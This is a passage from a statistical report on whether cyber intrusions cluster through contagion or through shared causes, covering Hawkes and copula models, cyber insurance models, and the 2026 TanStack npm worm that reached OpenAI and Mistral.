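A shared cause would also produce one dominant pattern. They explain the clustering by suggesting that attackers build tools that combine many exploits, and that attacks surge when a new tool comes into use. In that case, the tool causes all the attacks, and attacks on ssh do not cause attacks on email. A change in the number of companies sending logs could also produce this pattern. The normalised table is symmetric, so it does not show which service's attacks came first.

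Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2020), in *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, applied the model to disclosed US data breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They grouped breaches by type and target, and allowed breaches in one group to raise the rate in another. The model captured both kinds of clustering, and it fitted better when the extra rate caused by a breach peaked after a delay. With an exponential kernel, the extra rate is highest immediately after the breach, whereas with a delayed kernel, such as one proportional to u exp(−bu), it starts at zero, peaks after a time 1/b and then declines.

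A delay makes sense if intruders need time to use what they stole from one company against the next, or if a single supplier breach exposes many companies that disclose it at different times. Because the database records breaches by disclosure date, the delayed kernel may reflect how quickly companies disclose them rather than how quickly attacks spread.

### False self-excitation

Researchers in finance found this problem when fitting Hawkes processes to high-frequency trading data. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) fitted the model to Poisson events whose rate shifted between regimes. No event triggered any other, so the true branching ratio was zero, but the fits gave values close to 1. More generally, they found that such shifts significantly bias the estimated branching ratio upwards.

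If an analyst assumes that contagion causes all the clustering, a dispersion index of D implies a branching ratio n of 1 − 1/√D. The sector whose rate was 5 in half of all years and 15 in the rest had an index of 3.5, so the analyst would infer that n is 0.47. For the sector with three independent campaigns a year, the analyst would infer 0.68, even though no intrusion triggers another in either sector.

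The next table applies the same formula to the invented process from the previous section whose rate is constant within each year but varies between years.

| Counting period | Dispersion index | Implied branching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Four weeks | 1.6 | 0.21 |
| Thirteen weeks | 3.1 | 0.43 |
| Fifty-two weeks | 9.4 | 0.67 |

The implied value keeps rising because the model attributes a busy year to an increasingly long chain of intrusions. If the contagion were real and faded within days, the value would level off after a few weeks. Comparing several counting periods can therefore reveal a slowly changing rate, but it cannot distinguish contagion from campaigns that hit all their victims within a few days, because the implied value levels off for those too.

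The usual argument for Hawkes models rules out only a Poisson process with a constant rate. Hillairet and Lopez (2021) reason that a Poisson process is unsuitable because the gaps between cyber events are not independent and identically distributed, but a Poisson process with a changing rate also produces such gaps.

### Adding published vulnerabilities

The most direct response to the objection is to put shared causes into the model. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, added a second sum to the intensity, in which the publication of each software vulnerability temporarily raises the rate of attacks.

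They first demonstrated the bias with a simulation that had frequent, strong outside shocks and a true branching ratio of 0.71. A fit that included the shocks gave 0.69, while one that left them out gave 1.04, which would mean runaway growth. The simulation was a single record covering three days, so it shows that the bias can be large but not how large it usually is.

They then used Hackmageddon, a list of notable attacks that Paolo Passeri compiles from public reports. It has 2,528 attacks for 2021, the year they used for fitting. They tried three sets of vulnerabilities, each containing the previous one. The smallest had only those that Hackmageddon links to an attack. The next was a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The largest was all entries in the National Vulnerability Database with a severity score above 5 out of 10. All the fits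 used exponential kernels.

| Vulnerabilities in the model | Published in 2021 | Branching ratio | Attacks attributed directly to vulnerabilities | Goodness-of-fit p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 | – | – |
| Linked to a listed attack | 128 | 0.58 | 2% | 0.048 |
| Known to be exploited | 175 | 0.56 | 5% | 0.051 |
| Severity above 5 | 17,829 | 0.36 | 29% | 0.17 |

The fourth column is calculated from the fitted parameters. With the largest set of vulnerabilities, the model attributes 29% of attacks directly to vulnerabilities, 36% to earlier attacks and 35% to the background rate. When fitted without vulnerabilities, it attributes 61% to earlier attacks.

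The p-values come from a test that rescales the gaps between attacks by the fitted intensity. If the model is right, the rescaled gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The fit with the smallest set failed the test at the 5% level, the second barely passed, and the third passed comfortably. The test somewhat overstates how well the models fit because their parameters were estimated from the same attacks. The first two reductions in the branching ratio are well within the margin of error, so only the largest database clearly changed the result.

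Vulnerabilities probably did not cause that change. In the fit with the largest database, the effect of a vulnerability halves every nine hours, because the model uses the same decay rate for vulnerabilities and attacks. Exploitation usually takes much longer, as it did with Exchange.

The working week is a more mundane explanation. If both vulnerability notices and attack reports are more common from Monday to Friday, the number of new vulnerabilities acts as a proxy for the day of the week in the model. If weekend days had half as many attacks as weekdays, the daily counts would have a dispersion index of about 1.5 without any contagion, compared with about 2.4 implied by the Hawkes fit without vulnerabilities. The working week could therefore account for a noticeable share of the clustering.

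The list's daily dates also make the estimates less certain. When the model leaves out vulnerabilities, the estimated effect of an attack halves every 11 hours, but the list has about seven attacks per day and does not show their order within the day. Each entry is an event rather than a victim, and about 20% of entries cover several industries, so one entry may represent a whole campaign.

The parameters of a newer calibration, in *Multivariate Self-Exciting Processes with Dependencies (MSPD)* (Hillairet, 2026), imply almost the same branching ratio, 0.35. With these parameters, an extra attack leads to about 0.5 further attacks on average, and a hundred extra vulnerabilities lead to about eight attacks. Hillairet attributes the clustering to vulnerability disclosures as well as contagion.

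### How well the fits predict

Hillairet also regresses each month's number of Hackmageddon events on the previous month's, and notes that the two should be independent if a Poisson model is valid. For 2018 to 2022, Boumezoued and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91. But the yearly number of attacks in the list rose from 1,310 to 2,649 over that time. If monthly counts had been Poisson, with a mean that changed only once a year to match the yearly totals, the expected correlation would be about 0.88. Nearly all of the monthly correlation could therefore come from growth in attacks or in their coverage.

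The Hawkes fits are less exposed to this problem because they use a single year, but the growth still matters for forecasts. The researchers tested their model by simulating a year of attacks 10,000 times with the 2021 parameters and comparing the results with 2022. All the fits imply slightly more than 2,500 attacks a year, with a standard deviation of about 130 without vulnerabilities and about 80 with the largest database. The actual 2022 total of 2,649 is consistent with both.

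The difference would still matter to an insurer that holds reserves for a one-in-200-year total. It would have to allow for about 330 attacks above the average in the first case and about 200 in the second. Both margins are probably too small, because they are calculated as if the background rate were known. Attacks in the list rose by 478 between 2018 and 2019.

The 2022 data also allow a stricter test of the fit with the largest database. High-severity vulnerabilities increased by 25% that year, which under this fit should have raised the number of attacks by about 11%, but attacks rose by only 5%. One year is weak evidence, and the new vulnerabilities may have been less useful to attackers, but this result would be expected if the database was partly a proxy for calendar time.

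These estimates require exact dates. Boumezoued and colleagues also tried fitting simulated data by matching the number of attacks in successive intervals. This recovered the overall rate but not the branching ratio, because several combinations of background rate and contagion fitted equally well. The likelihood method, which uses the date of every event, recovered both. Cherkaoui Tangi, one of the three researchers, also compared two ways of calculating the likelihood and found that the simpler one works well only when attacks differ little in how contagious they are.

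### What the branching ratio implies for defenders

If the branching ratio is 0.61, preventing one attack prevents about 1.6 others. At 0.36 it prevents about 0.6 others, and if shared causes explain all the clustering it prevents none. Defenders therefore need to know what causes the clustering, even if forecasters do not.

Boumezoued and colleagues added a second phase to their model to study the response to a wave of attacks. From a chosen day onwards, new vulnerabilities no longer have an effect. Defenders can also lower the background rate, reduce the remaining influence of past attacks and make future attacks less contagious. The researchers fitted only the first phase to data and chose the settings for the second themselves, because response times differ between companies and the list does not show whether victims were reinfected after patching.

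In the main scenario, an insurer can help five clients a day for ten days, and the response begins on day three. Cutting the background rate by 34% was enough to keep the expected number of new cases within capacity. Reducing the influence of past attacks had little effect on the total, because in the fitted kernel an attack's influence fades within a day or two. If contagion took weeks, cleaning up earlier victims would matter more.

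Much of the scenario's success also comes from assuming that vulnerabilities have no effect. That change alone would eventually reduce the expected rate from about seven attacks a day to 3.8, which is below the insurer's capacity. But no insurer can stop researchers from finding new flaws or make every client patch them immediately.

### Models with chosen parameters

Jang and Oh (2020), in *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance*, model two types of risk with shared shocks and contagion. Shocks arrive as a Poisson process, and each one raises the rates of both types at once. Events then trigger more events of their own type but none of the other. If a shock directly causes two events of each type and both branching ratios are 0.5, it leads to a total of four of each on average.

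The two types are correlated only because of the shocks, and contagion then increases the damage. The same structure could describe two firms that share a supplier. Jang and Oh derive the averages, variances and correlation of the total losses, and use numerical examples to show how an insurer could set premiums.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models how much one organisation should spend on security as attacks arrive. Each attack succeeds with a probability that depends on the organisation's level of protection, which loses value over time. Blocked and successful attacks raise the rate of later attacks equally, so the best policy is to spend more after an attack.

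They chose the Hawkes parameters rather than estimating them, because published estimates describe attacks worldwide rather than attacks on one organisation. Their values give a branching ratio of 0.6, an average delay of 24 days and about 60 attacks a year, which they consider reasonable because it is in line with an industry survey. If each attack has a 65% chance of success and each successful attack causes an average loss of $10,000, the expected loss without further investment is about $390,000 a year.

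To measure the effect of clustering, Callegaro and colleagues made the influence of each attack fade faster, and found that the best level of investment fell substantially. But this change also reduces the branching ratio from 0.6 to 0.18 and the expected number of attacks in the year from about 61 to 33. At least part of the difference in investment therefore comes from fewer attacks. A cleaner comparison would raise the background rate to keep the expected number of attacks the same.

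*Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions* (2026) develops methods for learning a good defence when the parameters are unknown. Its opening example is a breach involving the teaching platform Canvas, after which the University of California, Berkeley temporarily restricted access. In that breach, one supplier exposed its customers. A defence trained to predict more attacks after each incident would respond to such a breach, but protecting Berkeley could not prevent the other customers' losses.

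### Epidemic models

A linear Hawkes process has an unlimited supply of targets. In a real outbreak, compromised and patched machines leave the pool, so later intrusions trigger fewer new ones. If an Exchange intrusion had led to two others on average when nearly 400,000 servers were exposed, the same behaviour would lead to about 0.4 with 82,000 left, and the outbreak would die out.

Epidemic models include this depletion. The SIR model classifies firms as susceptible, infected or removed. Removed firms have recovered or secured their systems. New infections depend on the numbers of both infected and susceptible firms.

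*A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* adds random variation to the infection and recovery rates and lets malware spread between subsidiaries of the same company. The paper fits six parameters to the daily number of victims of the LockBit ransomware group from May to July 2024. For the smallest firms, the fitted infection rate divided by the recovery rate is 0.81. Early in an outbreak, this ratio plays the same role as the branching ratio, though spread within larger companies adds to it.

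The victim data did not include firm size, so the researchers used each industry's share of attacks to estimate how many firms of each size LockBit had infected. The infection curve is therefore fitted to partly reconstructed data. They then simulated losses for 2,929 firms in the Paris region. In the simulation, an insurer had a 50% chance of having to pay up to two days' worth of revenue over a 100-day episode.

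The fit does not test whether LockBit victims infected one another, because a group that became busier and then slowed down would produce a similar curve. LockBit's affiliates typically break into each victim separately, so the number of victims depends largely on how many affiliates are active and what access they can buy or steal.

Even an epidemic can affect an insurer's clients like a shared cause. Hillairet, Lopez and d'Oultremont (2022) describe an earlier model which assumes that clients are more likely to be infected from outside than by one another, because they are a small part of the exposed population. Under this assumption, the outside epidemic raises their losses together, and protecting one client does little to protect the others.

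### Tests that could separate the causes

Campaign labels would help most in separating contagion from shared causes. An analyst could fit the Hawkes model once to all intrusions and once to only the first intrusion in each campaign. If shared causes explain the clustering within campaigns, the branching ratio should be much lower in the second fit. But contagion within a campaign would lower it too, so the labels should also record how the attackers got in. Entry with a password stolen from an earlier victim is evidence of contagion, as is entry by a worm like the one that spread through TanStack's software packages in 2026. Two intrusions through the same published flaw are not evidence of contagion, even if they occur a day apart.

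An easier test uses the publication dates of vulnerabilities and needs only existing data. Boumezoued and colleagues excluded vulnerabilities with severity scores of 5 or less, since none scoring below 5 appeared among the known exploited ones. Adding only these excluded vulnerabilities to the model should leave the branching ratio unchanged. If the ratio falls from 0.61 to around 0.36 again, the publication dates are acting as a proxy for calendar effects such as the day of the week. Including the day of the week in the background rate would also test this.

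Even a careful version of the shock model can overestimate or underestimate contagion. It overestimates contagion when the data omit a shared cause, such as a new criminal tool or a leaked exploit, because it treats the resulting clustering as self-excitation. It can underestimate contagion because vendors sometimes publish a vulnerability after attackers have begun using it, as happened with Exchange. The model could then attribute attacks triggered by earlier intrusions to the publication.

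Comparing the models' forecasts with later data could show which one describes the bursts better. Suppose 23 more attacks than usual arrive within an hour. The fit without vulnerabilities predicts about 36 additional attacks, most within three days. The fit with the largest database predicts about 13, and a model of one-off campaigns predicts none. With enough such bursts, it would be easy to tell which prediction is most accurate.

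Zeller and Scherer (2021), in *A comprehensive model for cyber risk based on marked point processes*, offer a suitable alternative to compare with Hawkes models. Their framework covers both targeted and untargeted attacks. Related work by the same researchers uses Poisson arrivals with a component for common vulnerabilities, so incidents can cluster without triggering one another. A fair test would fit both kinds of model, along with a Poisson model whose rate changes slowly, to the same years and compare the probabilities they assign to each day of the next year.

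A Hawkes model that forecasts intrusions well may be all an insurer needs, but its accuracy would not show that stopping one intrusion prevents others. Feller's "spurious contagion" shows that a forecast can be right without any real contagion. To test whether stopping one intrusion prevents others, researchers would need to observe the effect of an intervention, for example by cleaning up victims' systems in a random order. If contagion matters, the business partners of the victims cleaned up first should suffer fewer intrusions afterwards than the partners of those cleaned up later.

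## Measuring whether firms are compromised together

Suppose the invented sector with 12 victims a year and a variance of 120 contains 1,000 firms, each with a 1.2% chance of compromise in a year. If intrusions are independent, attackers compromise any two given firms in the same year about once in 6,900 years. If every pair of firms is equally correlated, this happens about once in 4,000 years. If the firms are instead divided into 50 groups of 20, each with its own IT supplier, and intrusions are correlated only within a group, the yearly count can have the same mean and variance. But attackers then compromise two given firms in the same year about once in 170 years if the firms share a group, and about once in 6,900 years if they don't.

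An insurer that covers the whole sector may not need to know which firms each campaign compromised, but anyone concerned about two particular firms does. Yearly totals do not contain that information.

### The correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes

For each firm, record a 1 if attackers compromised it at least once in the period and a 0 if they did not. If the two firms' chances of a 1 are p₁ and p₂, and the chance that both are 1 is p₁₂, the intrusion correlation is

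ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

When both firms have the same chance p of being compromised, this rearranges to p₁₂ = p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 5% and ρ at 0.1, the chance of joint compromise is 0.725%, nearly three times the 0.25% under independence. If one firm has been compromised, the other's chance rises from 5% to 14.5%.

The dispersion index of the yearly total depends on the pairwise correlations only through their average, ρ. For n firms with equal p, the index is (1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. An index of 10 among 1,000 firms requires a ρ of about 0.009. In the version with 50 groups, the correlation is 0.48 within a group and zero elsewhere, but fewer than 2% of pairs are in the same group, so the average is the same.

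A low correlation can be misleading when the firms' risks differ. Suppose a careful firm has a 1% chance of compromise and a careless one 10%, and every campaign that compromises the careful firm also compromises the careless one. The correlation is then only 0.30. For unequal firms, it is better to also report the chance that each firm is compromised given that the other is.

The correlation between firms' outcomes, like the dispersion index, depends on the length of the period. A campaign that enters one firm on Monday and another that Friday contributes to the correlation between their monthly outcomes but not their daily ones.

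Estimating ρ for a single pair of firms from their own history is impractical. Even at a correlation of 0.1, two firms that each have a 5% yearly risk would both be compromised in the same year only about once every 138 years. Analysts therefore have to pool many pairs, but a large number of jointly compromised pairs can still be very little evidence, because a single campaign with 40 victims produces 780 of them.

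Pooling can also make independent intrusions look correlated. For example, every firm in one industry might have a 1% risk and every firm in another a 9% risk, with all intrusions independent. An analyst who assumes that every firm has the average risk of 5% and looks at pairs from the same industry will find a correlation of about 0.03. Because firms in the same industry also tend to use the same software, the analyst could wrongly attribute this correlation to the software.

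### Three models of joint compromise

In the beta-binomial model, all firms share the same chance of compromise θ in a given year, but θ changes from year to year. It follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Once θ is fixed, the firms are independent. The average of θ gives the chance for one firm, and the average of θ² gives the chance for two, which leads to

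p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

For p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.45 and b is 8.55. If j of the first i firms examined have been compromised, the chance that the next firm has been compromised is (a + j)/(a + b + i). Each victim raises the chance for the next firm because it is evidence of a dangerous year, which is again Feller's "spurious contagion".

The one-factor latent model gives each firm a hidden level of danger,

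Zᵢ = √r M + √(1 − r) εᵢ

Here M is a factor common to all firms, such as how active attackers are, and εᵢ is noise specific to the firm, both with a standard normal distribution. Attackers compromise the firm if Zᵢ exceeds a threshold, which is 1.645 for a 5% chance of compromise. Banks model loan defaults the same way. The parameter r is the correlation between firms' hidden levels Zᵢ, and it is much larger than the intrusion correlation ρ. With a 5% chance of compromise, an r of about 0.31 gives a ρ of 0.1, so anyone who mistakes a published r for ρ will greatly overestimate the chance that firms are compromised together.

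The shared-event model splits each firm's rate of intrusions into parts. One part, aᵢ, comes from events that hit only that firm. The rest comes from events that hit several firms at once, each with its own rate and its own list of victims. If two firms each have a total rate λ, and events that hit both arrive at rate c, both escape for a time t with probability exp(−(2λ − c)t). The intrusion correlation is then

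ρ = [exp(ct) − 1] / [exp(λt) − 1]

For short periods this is close to c/λ, the share of a firm's intrusions that also hit the other firm. Nuclear reliability engineers call the equivalent share for backup equipment the beta factor. It is the simplest such split because it assumes each failure disables either one component or all of them. Suppose each of two emergency generators has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. With a beta factor of 0.1, that chance rises to about 11 in 10,000, almost all from shared causes.

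The table compares the three models for an insurer with a very large number of clients, with p at 5% and ρ at 0.1 in each model. The shared-event column assumes that a common event hits every client. If the clients were independent, almost exactly 5% of them would be compromised every year.

| Share of clients compromised in a year | Beta-binomial | One-factor | Shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 36% | 30% | Never |
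| Above 25% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Above 50% | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Above 90% | 5 in 10 billion | 5 in 10 million | 0.5% |

The first two models are hard to tell apart until about half of the clients are hit. In the shared-event model, by contrast, about 4.5% of clients are hit in an ordinary year, and all of them are hit about once every 190 years. An insurer with twenty years of data from this model would most likely see no sign of dependence.

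The models also differ for small groups. If two firms have been compromised, the chance that a third has been too is 22% in the beta-binomial model, 25% in the one-factor model and 73% in the shared-event model. The correlation between pairs of firms is therefore not enough to calculate the chance that three or more are compromised together.

The one-factor model also badly underestimates the chance of joint compromise when intrusions are rare and usually come through a common supplier. A yearly risk of 0.1% per firm, rather than 5%, might be reasonable for intrusions by a highly skilled intelligence service. With r still at 0.31, this lower risk reduces the chance that one firm is hit, given that the other was, from 14.5% to about 1.6%. In a shared-event model with a beta factor of 0.1, that chance stays at about 10%.

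A common event may hit only some firms. Böhme and colleagues illustrate this with 200 firms, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million, for an expected total loss of $40 million. A common trial, such as the discovery of a flaw in standard software, determines a fraction of each firm's risk. When that fraction is 0.3, they find a non-negligible chance of losing $100 million in total. If each firm follows the common trial with probability 0.3 and its own trial otherwise, about 88 firms suffer losses in a year with the common event and 28 in a year without it. The chance of 100 or more losses is then about 1%, although the correlation between any two firms' losses is only 0.09.

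### Evidence from decoy computers

The best-known attempt to estimate such correlations from data is Böhme and Kataria's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (2006). They distinguished global correlation, between firms, from internal correlation, between the computers on one firm's network. An insider attack might damage many of one firm's computers but no other firm's, so it has high internal and low global correlation. Worms such as Blaster and Sasser, which spread through flaws in Windows, were the threat that had alarmed insurers.

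Böhme and Kataria's companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), explains that global correlation affects the premium an insurer has to charge, while internal correlation affects whether a firm wants insurance at all. They simulated a market with both kinds of correlation to find the combinations under which it could survive.

Correlation between a firm's computers also affects how risk per computer translates into risk per firm. In a firm with 1,000 computers, each with a 1% yearly chance of compromise, at least one intrusion a year is almost certain if the compromises are independent. If the computers are always compromised together, the firm's yearly chance of an intrusion is 1%, but an intrusion compromises all of them.

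Böhme and Kataria used records of attack intensity over time from honeypots, decoy computers that imitate vulnerable machines and record what attackers do to them. Böhme, Laube and Riek later reported that there were 35 sensors, spread around the world. Böhme and Kataria fitted and compared a beta-binomial model and a one-factor model to estimate the correlation between firms. They estimated internal correlation separately, and presented all the results as rough ranges for realistic values.

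They also used a t-copula, which links variables in a way that lets extreme values coincide. One can build it by multiplying correlated normal variables by the same random scale. When the scale is large, every sensor can record an extreme value at once, which is very unlikely in a one-factor model with normal noise. The fit gave evidence of positive dependence between the sensors, which is a good reason to reject the assumption that attacks are independent. However, Böhme and colleagues caution that the sensors recorded threats rather than losses or claims.

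Even when attacks on two firms are perfectly correlated, their intrusions can have almost any positive correlation. Suppose that two firms are attacked in exactly the same months, which are half of all months, and that 2% of attacked months end in an intrusion at each firm. If each firm's defences succeed or fail independently, the intrusion correlation is only 0.01. If both firms run the same software and the attack works only when that software has an unpatched flaw, the correlation is 1.

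Traffic from that era is a poor guide to current intrusions for other reasons too. A worm that tries addresses at random will eventually reach every sensor, so sensors around the world record a wave at about the same time. Neither the SolarWinds back door nor the stolen Drift tokens would have left a trace on a decoy whose operator was not a customer of the supplier. Mass exploitation of internet-facing software, as in the Exchange campaign, is the closest current equivalent, and honeypots may still provide useful data on it. The 2006 study's method is more useful than its numbers for studying today's firms.

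### Insurers' models

Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, stopped covering cyber risk in the early 2000s because they feared a "cyber hurricane." Since then, actuaries have built models that separate ordinary claims from claims that arrive together.

Awiszus and colleagues group an insurer's clients by similar characteristics and model each type of incident in each group. Incidents they class as idiosyncratic are independent between firms, so an insurer can reduce the relative variation in the total by adding clients. For systematic risk, which comes from vulnerabilities that firms share, they suggest a Cox process, a Poisson process whose rate is itself random. The clients' rates depend on common factors, such as the discovery of exploits in widely used software, and incidents at different firms are independent once those factors are known. Their systemic category, which covers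 contagion, requires other tools, including models of networks and of strategic behaviour.

A smoothly changing rate in a Cox process has little effect on how often two firms are both compromised. If the rate's standard deviation is a fraction v of its mean, and each firm's yearly risk p is small, the chance that both are compromised is about p²(1 + v²). The v of 16% that could explain Shim and colleagues' index for all sectors would raise that chance by less than 3%. To produce a correlation of 0.1 between two firms at a 5% risk, the rate would need a standard deviation of about one and a half times its mean. A shared factor can vary that much only if it occasionally jumps, and it then behaves much like a shared event.

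Tiny correlations still matter to an insurer because they add up. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, treat such "micro-correlations" as one of three features that make catastrophe risks hard to manage, along with fat tails and extreme losses that tend to coincide. With a v of 20% and a 5% risk, the correlation between two clients is about 0.002, which is negligible for any one pair. Across 10,000 clients, that correlation makes the variance of the total about 22 times what it would be under independence. An insurer and a forecaster interested in two firms can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the dependence in the same data is important.

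Zeller and Scherer's model is closer to the shared-event approach, with separate processes for incidents at a single firm and for systemic events that can strike many policyholders. It is a marked point process, meaning that each event has a time and additional information attached. They demonstrate the model by simulation, and their review of earlier work shows how little could be estimated from data. Most earlier models of dependence assumed a copula, a linear correlation or a network along which infections spread. As an exception, Eling and Jung found dependence between monthly breach losses in different industries, but industry totals cannot show which firms were hit together.

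Insurers do not always collect the information these models need. According to research that Zeller and Scherer review, most US insurers' questionnaires focused more on the amount and type of data a client held than on its technical infrastructure. Insurers often set prices by looking at competitors or guessing. In a dissertation that builds on the same model, Zeller uses a simplified version to show how far risk management depends on better data collection.

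An insurer with complete records of its own clients might still be unable to calculate the distribution of total losses. Böhme and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this distribution cannot be calculated from a random sample of firms if a few firms in the network have a very large number of connections, as is the case in many natural networks. An insurer's clients are at best a random sample.

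They also distinguish correlation from what economists call interdependent security, where one firm's weak defences raise another's risk. In their simplest version, a firm that would have a 5% risk alone, and is connected to an equally risky partner with a strength of 0.2, has a risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95%. The connection changes how likely each firm is to suffer a loss, which is a separate question from whether the losses coincide. In their literature review, they found no empirical estimate of the strength of such connections in a real network.

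Other models start from a particular disaster. Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re developed one that estimates the insurance industry's losses from a major malware event. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) models the failure of a cloud provider. Interruptions strike clients separately in its standard regime, but in its stressed regime every client of the failed provider is interrupted for the same length of time.

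Each client's loss in their model depends on its turnover, the share of its cloud activity that relies on the provider, and how quickly it recovers. For example, a fully dependent client loses the equivalent of four days of activity in a three-day outage followed by two days of gradual recovery. A backup plan that starts after one day and halves the remaining loss reduces that to two and a half days, but does not change which clients are affected.

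They use the model to recommend how an insurer should balance its clients between providers. They chose a mathematical model partly because data on losses are scarce, and they assumed, rather than estimated, that a provider's customers are perfectly dependent in the stressed regime. That assumption is sensible for a stress test of outages but would be much too strong for intrusions, because a cloud provider's failure can stop every customer's work without anyone entering a customer's systems. One of their motivating examples, the 2021 fire at a data centre owned by the French company OVHcloud, was an accident. Some customers also lost their backups, which were in the building that burned down.

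### Shared technology

Data on which technologies firms use are much more plentiful than data on joint intrusions. In *Managing Cyber Risk*, Mishra introduces an analysis of 2,928 firms in the Russell 3000, an index of US public companies. ISS-Corporate, which rates companies' cyber risk, conducted the analysis and found that more than 90% of the firms used certain third-party technologies. More than 1,000 combinations of supplier and technology were each used by more than 10% of the firms.

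Two firms chosen at random from this group would both use a technology that 90% of the group uses about 81% of the time. On average, they would also have at least ten of the 1,000 combinations in common. Almost any two large US companies therefore share suppliers. Knowing that they do is little help in estimating their joint risk without also knowing which suppliers they share and what access those suppliers have.

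Market shares also suggest that many firms depend on the same suppliers. *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, by Asiedu, Fullam and colleagues at CyberCube, puts Amazon Web Services at 31% of the global cloud market and Windows at 72% of desktop operating systems. CyberCube sells catastrophe models to insurers. Smaller cloud providers often use Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's infrastructure instead of their own, so two firms with different providers may still depend on the same data centres.

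In CyberCube's commercial model, the benefit of spreading clients across regions almost disappears for the worst events. Spreading them across regions reduces the loss expected once in 200 years by 2%, while spreading them across technologies reduces it by 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about shared technology, so they are not independent evidence for those assumptions.

The ISS-Corporate analysis also counted incidents, mainly from the breach registers of 32 US states. Over the two years to the end of 2023, it found 693 incidents at 310 firms. About a third of the incidents (232) involved a supplier or other third party. If the incidents had been spread at random across the firms studied, they would have hit about 617 firms. The actual number was half that, which suggests that risk differs greatly between firms, although firms that operate in more states can also appear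 in more registers.

The 232 third-party incidents are few compared with the number of relationships that could have led to one. A thousand combinations, each including at least 10% of the firms, make more than 290,000 links between a firm and a supplier's technology. In an average year, fewer than one in 2,500 of these links led to a recorded third-party incident. The true rate is higher, because the registers mainly cover breaches of personal data and firms do not detect or report every incident. But it would have to be hundreds of times higher before sharing a supplier came close to implying compromise through that supplier.

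The one-third share can serve as a beta factor only if every third-party incident at one firm also hits the other. Suppose two firms share a supplier with 293 customers in the index, and all of the first firm's third-party incidents come through that supplier. If each breach reaches ten of the customers at random, in line with the averages for supply chain attacks, only about 1% of the first firm's incidents would also hit the second. The share rises to 33% if each breach reaches every customer.

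The share could also understate common causes, because firms breached through the Exchange flaws would probably count as direct victims. But it also includes thefts of data from suppliers, which are not intrusions at the firm itself. To estimate an intrusion correlation, an analyst would need to know, for each incident, whether anyone entered the firm's own systems and how.

A firm's own defences make it less likely to be compromised along with other firms that use the same technology. CyberCube estimates that if every client moved from basic to advanced patching, network segmentation and backups, the once-in-200-years loss would fall by 80% for widespread ransomware but only 22% for a widespread outage. A customer can do little about a provider that is down, but it can often keep out an intruder who has reached the provider, as Okta did in the Drift campaign. Correlations estimated from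 outages are therefore likely to be too high for intrusions, even when the firms and the supplier are the same.

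## The record of campaigns that reached several AI developers

In May 2026, a worm hidden in open-source software packages reached employees' devices at both OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral within about two days. It is the clearest public case of one campaign entering the systems of two AI developers. Most other recent incidents that journalists have linked to several AI developers were breaches of a supplier, and nobody has confirmed that the intruders then entered the developers' own systems. These breaches can expose a developer's secrets, but they do not count towards the intrusion correlation.

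### The TanStack worm

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, according to VentureBeat (2026). A badly configured workflow ran an outsider's code with TanStack's privileges, which let the attackers tamper with the release process and take a token that authorised publication, without stealing a maintainer's password. The malicious packages carried valid records of where and how TanStack had built them.

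The worm, called Mini Shai-Hulud, searched infected machines for passwords and access keys. The security company StepSecurity detected it within 20 minutes, but within hours it had spread to more than 160 packages, including Mistral's.

Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to one developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure. Late on 11 May and early on 12 May, the worm published infected versions of the packages that Mistral's customers use to connect to its models. Each stayed online for about three hours. The npm versions failed because they referred to a missing file. The version on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, ran on Linux machines and collected passwords and keys.

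The worm reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the company confirmed unauthorised access to some of the internal source code repositories that those employees could use. The attackers took "limited credential material" from the repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that they had taken anything else from the repositories, reached customer data or production systems, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials to get back in.

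The repositories also held signing certificates, which prove to a computer that an app really comes from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced them as a precaution and told Mac users to update its apps by 12 June. Both intrusions therefore put the distribution of software to customers at risk. Mistral's attackers published infected packages under its name, while OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates.

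Neither company has said exactly when its devices were infected. Mistral's device was presumably infected by late 11 May, when the first of its malicious packages appeared, and OpenAI's were infected by 13 May at the latest. A weekly count of intrusions would place both compromises in the same week. They appear to share a cause, since both companies name TanStack as the origin and neither suggests that the other infected it.

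The attackers do not seem to have singled out AI developers. TanStack's libraries are general web tools, and the worm also hit UiPath, which sells office automation software. The worm did look for the configuration files of AI coding tools, but these are now common on programmers' machines everywhere. As with SolarWinds, the attackers may have been able to enter many more organisations than they cared about. OpenAI's statement describes automated credential theft and no later activity by a human intruder.

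### OpenAI's unfinished defences

OpenAI had a similar incident six weeks earlier. On 31 March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a library that programs use to send requests over the web. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated workflow the company used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran that version. The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps.

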